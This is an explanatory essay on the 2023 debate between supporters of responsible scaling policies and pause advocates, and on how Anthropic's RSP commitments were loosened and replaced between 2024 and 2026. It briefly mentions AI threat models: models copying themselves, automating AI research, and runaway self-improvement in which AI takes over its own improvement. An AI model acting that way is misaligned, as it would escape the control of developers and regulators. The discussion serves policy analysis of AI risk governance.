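Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, commented under *RSPs are pauses done right* that policymakers would get a misleadingly good impression of RSPs. He thought a good RSP would name specific tests, the scores at which scaling would stop, and the safeguards that would then apply, with evidence that the plan would work. It would also include a way to deal with a rival that published a weaker policy or none. He found that companies had actually written fairly vague promises to improve security and work out the rest later. He feared that supporters would describe the strong policy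 to governments, which would then endorse the vague one.

Another commenter replied that nobody yet knew how to write the policy Wasil wanted. Wasil agreed, and thought ARC Evals and Anthropic should tell governments this and warn them that a pause might have to last decades. He believed he could improve on Anthropic's commitments in a week or two, but conceded that Anthropic might find his version too burdensome.

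Wasil said he would be more sympathetic if supporters presented RSPs as useful while they waited for a moratorium, a global cap on computing power or a licensing system. Hubinger answered that he "definitely" agreed, and that he wanted to help pause advocates make more concrete demands, not to stop them. The two were therefore close on policy but disagreed about what a busy official would take away from the documents. Hubinger's title added to the dispute. One reader took it to mean that everyone else was doing pauses wrong. Hubinger said it meant that RSPs were the right way to pause, as far as he knew, and that he stood by it.

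In the dialogue with Greenblatt, Habryka objected to the term "responsible scaling policy" because it implied that responsible scaling was possible and that companies should continue by default. He preferred "Conditional Pause Commitments", under which a company would say when it would stop and when it would resume. Greenblatt thought this was a better name, though it left out the safeguards.

In a discussion with Hubinger, Habryka also disputed that Anthropic had said when it would stop. He read the policy as only a list of things Anthropic would do before continuing, all of which it was confident it could do. A commenter under Soares's post agreed, arguing that Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model but could keep that promise with a blog post proposing an updated version of its usual training method and better security. Someone else answered that conditional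 pauses are meant to work this way. A company that prepares its safeguards in time never has to stop, so it has a reason to prepare them early. A prediction market then gave a 35% chance that the security requirements would make Anthropic pause for at least a month, and the sceptical commenter took this as a sign that the promise might be firmer than it looked.

Anthropic's policy supports part of each reading. It stated a condition for stopping at ASL-3, but Anthropic itself would judge whether it had met the requirements.

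Habryka called the missing ASL-4 rules an IOU. Greenblatt put the chance at about 60% that Anthropic would publish ASL-4 tests and reasonably specific safeguards within two years, provided that no model reached ASL-3 in that time. Habryka worried about the other 40%, in which case the policy would have won Anthropic the support of people who would otherwise have criticised it, and then failed. He said that most people in AI safety already worked for AGI companies, and he expected their careers and reputations to depend on those companies even more in a few years. He thought that if he waited to object until the policy was clearly not serious, it might be too late.

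This objection is a more specific version of the claim that RSPs cause delay, with an explanation of who would lose the ability to push for something stronger and why. Greenblatt considered it a reasonable concern. He expected ARC Evals, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and some of Anthropic's staff to hold the company to its commitments, and he wanted employees of AI companies to write down in advance what would make them "loudly quit".

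### The burden of proof

In a defence of the March letter posted under *RSPs are pauses done right*, Aguirre objected to calling a pause temporary, as Anthropic had called its own conditional pause. Aguirre thought that developers might reach a point, or might already have reached it, where nobody knew how to make the next generation of models safe, and that doing so might even be impossible. Assuming from the start that a pause will end once the right safeguards are in place means assuming that such safeguards exist.

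Joe Collman, another critic, doubted that an RSP would produce a halt, and asked Greenblatt under Leahy and Alfour's post why he was confident that it would. Collman argued that unless every developer had signed up to the same objective tests, a company could always say that the danger was fairly high but that stopping alone would not help. He also asked what an RSP would have achieved if a company stopped for reasons that were not in it. Greenblatt replied that he had been disputing what other people believed, and that his own estimate of under 5% assumed that a regulator required the policies, which left Collman's question unanswered for voluntary policies.

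Collman also pointed out that tests cover only the problems someone has thought of. He wanted strong evidence that no unimagined problem could cause a catastrophe, and a pause wherever that risk was too hard to estimate. Hubinger said this was why he hoped for tests of whether developers understood their models. Collman did not expect anyone to invent a good enough test before it was needed, but thought governments should require one anyway.

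In the meantime, he suggested that companies adopt "unreasonably conservative" limits, relax them only after outside experts had reviewed a convincing argument, and say openly that a pause might last for years. He also wanted each company to publish one policy for acting alone and another for acting under an agreement with its rivals, so readers could see how much competition was weakening its promises. Hubinger, who noted that he was not a lawyer, thought antitrust law made this impossible unless the White House granted an exemption.

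The burden of proof matters most in a grey zone, where a developer can show neither that a model's risk is low nor that it is high. Soares wanted companies not to scale by default, and to name the circumstances in which they would need to. He wrote that there was "no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now", and wanted an indefinite pause. He still thought it was good for companies to start saying when they would stop, and he thought testing might make the need for a shutdown obvious sooner. He also asked what governments would do if the leading companies stopped and small research groups were not far behind.

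One commenter on his post worried that governments would copy the RSP approach and let companies continue until auditors could prove danger, whereas other high-risk industries have to prove safety first. Another agreed that developers should probably have to prove safety, but pointed out that the evidence might come only from larger models, which nobody could build until they had the evidence. Greenblatt thought it quite unlikely that anyone would be able to prove a powerful model safe from its internal workings within five years, so a rule requiring this would be close to a ban, which Soares would have seen as an advantage. In 2023, deciding who had the burden of proof therefore largely meant deciding whether to stop development.

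The commenter who had defended the letter's six-month pause shared Hubinger's intuition that the next models would be safe, but did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk of extinction below 1% for each tenfold increase in computing power. In a population of eight billion, a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. The commenter accepted that the conditions for ending a pause might look much like an RSP, but wanted a moratorium until countries had agreed on widely acceptable RSPs.

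### Would the public support a pause?

Pause advocates held protests on 21 October and argued that most of the public was already on their side. Polls that autumn repeatedly found that people thought AI was dangerous and wanted to prevent a catastrophe. Some of Leahy and Alfour's colleagues felt limited to ideas that politicians consider respectable. Leahy and Alfour told them that they were setting those limits themselves. Wasil also thought that a moratorium became less realistic each time ARC Evals or Anthropic implied it was unrealistic. Another commenter under *RSPs are pauses done right* argued that governments are quite willing to make their citizens poorer without a rigorous cost-benefit analysis, and that campaigners could win early victories by getting AI banned from particular uses.

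However, people who tell a pollster that AI is dangerous have not agreed to any particular pause. One commenter on Hubinger's essay ranked a "hardcore" pause above RSPs, and RSPs well above a weak pause. The hardcore version would first stop production of Nvidia's H100 chips for a while, then halt progress in algorithms, and finally stop scaling, perhaps for 20 years. It would need extensive international cooperation. Greenblatt thought a halt to hardware would be extremely difficult to carry out. A pause on scaling alone would be easier, but he doubted it would do much good.

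Greenblatt said that if he were running the United States he would probably slow scaling considerably, but would rely mainly on safety standards similar to RSPs because international coordination was weak. Daniel Filan replied under Leahy and Alfour's post that someone running the United States would be in a great position to improve that coordination. Greenblatt thought it would probably still be hard to get that much cooperation. Filan answered that people certainly would not get it if they never said what they thought would be better.

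## What became of the commitments, 2024 to 2026

ARC Evals predicted in September 2023 that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Anthropic said in 2026 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks in that time. By early 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had such a framework, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

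Some governments then made such documents compulsory. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all ask developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Hubinger had hoped for much more. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that regulation had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under set circumstances. He found that policymakers cared enormously about whether a rule would slow the industry, so it was much easier to require things that companies already did.

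Wasil's fear that governments would endorse vague policies was fairly well founded, but the new laws don't show that legislators would have passed anything stricter if RSPs had never existed.

### ASL-3 and the grey zone

Anthropic had already loosened several of the precise terms of its first policy before it had to apply them. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the revisions. In October 2024 the company stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself as a trigger for ASL-3, because it no longer thought that ability, at the level it had chosen, required such strict safeguards. It dropped the sixfold safety margin because the science of testing could not support it, and began testing every six months instead of every three. It also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without basic techniques for drawing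 out a model's abilities.

The same revision widened the escape clause, which in version 1.0 had covered only an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund point out that under version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building a model at the level below, saying that dangerous abilities do not come in neat groups. Habryka had called this promise an IOU. Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

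Two months later Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards. The main worry was that a model could help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's models now passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the test results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. More than nine months after the activation, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

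The policy had succeeded in getting safeguards built. Anthropic treated an unclear result as a warning, and it developed filters to block dangerous requests and answers partly because the policy required them. It did not have to pause, but it did adjust the requirements. In the month of the activation, it amended the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from a few employees who might steal one.

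Anthropic had expected that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act too. Instead, it was unsure whether a model had reached the threshold. That uncertainty was enough to trigger ASL-3 but not to get governments or other companies to act, because it is much harder to persuade a rival to stop, or a legislature to make it stop, than to add safeguards of one's own when the evidence is unclear.

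This matters more at higher levels, where one company might be unable to afford the safeguards. A company in the grey zone also could not honestly use ARC Evals' escape clause, which required it to declare that catastrophic risks were immediate. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough to convince the world.

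Outside biology, Anthropic judged in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. But it said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

The grey zone is a much smaller problem under a rule that makes developers prove safety first, which Aguirre and others had wanted. Such a rule would have stopped Anthropic in May 2025 unless the new safeguards were enough to prove safety. It would also have needed a government willing to impose it.

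### Version 3.0

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. The new version dropped the promise to stop training or deploying models if Anthropic could not keep their risks acceptable, and it no longer listed safeguards for levels beyond the next one. The old policy would have required Anthropic, at ASL-4, to have security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, but the new one made this a recommendation to the industry. The ASL-3 safeguards stayed in place.

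Anthropic's reasons were that the grey zone had weakened the public case for action, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to implement the higher safeguards. It cited a report by the think tank RAND that described the strongest level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, as a sceptic had predicted in 2023, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

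The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Collman and Campos had asked for something like this in 2023, so that readers could see how much safety was being lost to competition. As Williams and Freund describe the change, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

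Two new documents replace the old promise. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets nonbinding public goals. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it assesses the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. If Anthropic decides the risk from the industry is high but goes ahead partly because its rivals are just as dangerous, it must explain this in the report and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. This is stricter in one respect than ARC Evals' escape clause, which did not require a company to tell the public anything.

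Anthropic still writes the reports, sets the goals and judges its own progress. It must bring in outside reviewers only if a model is "highly capable" and the published report leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for a review. Williams and Freund were at first unhappy that Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment, but came to think it was right to be honest about a promise it would not have kept. They still worried that other companies would drop their own pause commitments without adopting the new reports.

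Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger might rise slowly, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. He also took the change as further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI.

### What Anthropic still promises to delay for

An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the if-then commitments. It covers three situations:

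- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- **Every competitor at that level is careful.** If all of them can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and will delay until it does.
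- **One competitor finds a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race in which at least one company is careless, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. In April 2026, after readers asked, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

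The first two promises also depend on what counts as highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, steady or slowing overall progress does not meet the second condition, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic says it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this difficult to define. The revisions may well be improvements, but they show how much the company can still change the threshold as models approach it.

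### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and started pushing for the new policy the following month. He wrote that RSPs were originally meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators might adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He wrote that a substantial voluntary pause was "never a major part of the hope". He had never thought responsible companies should slow down on their own while others carried on.

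Karnofsky's 2023 essay, which valued RSPs mainly as a step towards consensus and regulation, is mostly consistent with this. But Anthropic's first policy committed the company to a unilateral pause, with only a narrow exception. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that the company is responsible for that impression.

Karnofsky thinks the old policy did real good at ASL-3, where the target was difficult but achievable. For ASL-4, however, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the model weights against state-backed attackers by then without something like a pause, possibly for years. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope that models crossed the thresholds later than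 expected.

The prospect of a pause also affected how the company judged its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would hurt the company badly and, in Karnofsky's view, do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the abilities in question, or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

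This is good evidence for what Aguirre said in 2023 about letting a company decide whether it may continue. Karnofsky concluded that Anthropic should remove the penalty so that its staff could describe the risks honestly. A commenter called aysja concluded instead that the pressure cast doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself at all. Aysja argued that the conflict between safety and commercial success would only grow, and that Anthropic would now be free to deploy very unsafe models. Karnofsky replied that he had been describing psychological pressure, the kind that makes people reluctant to admit mistakes, and that this was not a failure of governance.

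Karnofsky has also changed his mind about the immediate global pause that he said he would have preferred in 2023. In 2026 he wrote that, "with the benefit of hindsight", pausing then would have been worse than pausing at about the point where Anthropic's original policy implied stopping. In his view, the world would have lost a lot of useful safety research and learned less about AI, while avoiding almost no catastrophic risk.

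The models built since 2023 have not caused a catastrophe, which gives his view some support. But at the time he thought a catastrophe was hard to rule out, and taking that risk could have been a mistake even though none followed. He is also comparing an early pause with a later one that nobody has arranged. If the real alternative to pausing in 2023 was never pausing, his argument looks weaker. Habryka, who wanted AI slowed down, did not defend a 2023 pause on its own merits either. He would have supported a short one mainly because it would have made later pauses more likely, and he thought the ideal time to halt would be when models reached about the abilities he expected them to have in early 2027.

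### Was it a promise?

Habryka agreed that the old policy was unworkable and thought Anthropic should never have published it, but he still considered the change a broken promise. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Many of these conversations began when he complained that Anthropic was advancing the frontier of AI, and the employees pointed to the policy as the commitment he should hold the company to. Some told him that the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

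As public evidence, he cited a 2023 exchange in which someone complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause. Hubinger had answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. In 2026, Hubinger said he had been describing the policy's text and had made no claim about whether Anthropic would later change it. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then amends its privacy policy and shares them.

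Hubinger is right about the literal dispute in 2023, since the policy did state conditions. But the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, which depended on whether its leaders would still want to when the time came. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thought Hubinger's comment was a poor example of the problem, but agreed that Anthropic and many of its staff, himself included, had shown poor judgment by making the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be.

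Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, brought these exchanges to a wider audience in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought it was better to abandon the commitments openly than to break them quietly just before a release, but that Anthropic should stop using the word "commitment". By then, a prediction market Habryka had set up on whether the policy would ever force Anthropic to pause stood at about 0%.

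Hubinger conceded the larger question, saying that people should now put less weight on the original case for RSPs. He said the case had always depended on governments turning RSPs into regulation, which had become extremely unlikely. His 2023 essay confirms that the case depended on regulation. In it he also asked pause advocates to put their energy into RSPs at a time when, as Karnofsky later observed, the prospects for strong regulation were about as good as they have ever been.

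### Talent and money

Habryka's more serious complaint was that the AI safety movement had put most of its resources into conditional commitments when it could have asked governments to slow AI down directly. He wrote that it had to choose between the two in 2023, and estimated that around 60% of its talent and funding went to conditional commitments. Talented people joined METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, to build the "ifs", or went to work at companies and governments on the "thens". He now considers the effort a huge waste, and says that conditional commitments are dead.

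Several people thought Habryka was exaggerating. Karnofsky pointed out that testing for dangerous abilities had become popular before RSPs existed and was useful without them, and he believed that most people in AI safety worked on neither. A member of METR's staff said that only two or three of its employees had previously held full-time technical safety jobs. Another commenter replied by naming fourteen METR staff who had been involved in AI safety for years. The two commenters were counting different things, since many of the fourteen had been students, grantmakers or part-time researchers. Habryka later conceded that he had overstated the proportions, and guessed that the policy had determined perhaps 15–20% of Anthropic's safety-related work.

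Nobody has a reliable figure, but one person who had disagreed with Habryka about RSPs in 2023 later wrote that Habryka's view had aged better than their own, while rejecting parts of his new argument.

### What pause advocates asked for

Campaigners for a direct slowdown did not get one either, but Habryka thought they had done better than supporters of conditional rules. He cited proposals by members of Congress, including Bernie Sanders, for moratoriums on building data centres, though he thought many rested on confused worries about the environment. He also cited SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made developers liable for certain harms but never became law. He had seen no serious proposal to tie a law to a capability evaluation.

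Karnofsky saw almost no political appetite for slowing AI immediately, but more for rules based on testing. He argued that if RSPs were to be faulted for not producing a pause, the "pause now" movement should be faulted even more. Someone who had campaigned for a conditional treaty, and would gladly have accepted an unconditional one, found little appetite for either. The record since 2023 gives no strong reason to think that the people who worked on RSPs would have won a pause by campaigning for one.

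Some critics asked Anthropic for something short of a unilateral pause. Aysja complained that the company had not signed a public statement saying it would pause if everyone else did. I.M.J. McInnis wanted Dario Amodei to announce that a pause was possible and desirable, and argued that developers had a duty to help create the political will whose absence they lamented. Karnofsky replied to requests like Aysja's that he would not want Anthropic to press ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. But he thought some companies close behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity to catch up.

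By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was asking for something closer to what these critics wanted. In its roadmap of 19 October, it planned a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The following month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But he was convinced that developers had to slow down, and he proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

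On 30 November Anthropic delayed the release of its next model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and urged the federal government to provide for pauses in training, Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. In version 1.0 of its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic had promised to stop training as well as deployment if safeguards fell behind, but this was a delay in release. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, so the delay does not seem to have hurt it much, at least with investors. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. A six-week delay hardly meets that condition, but Amodei said he could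 extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.
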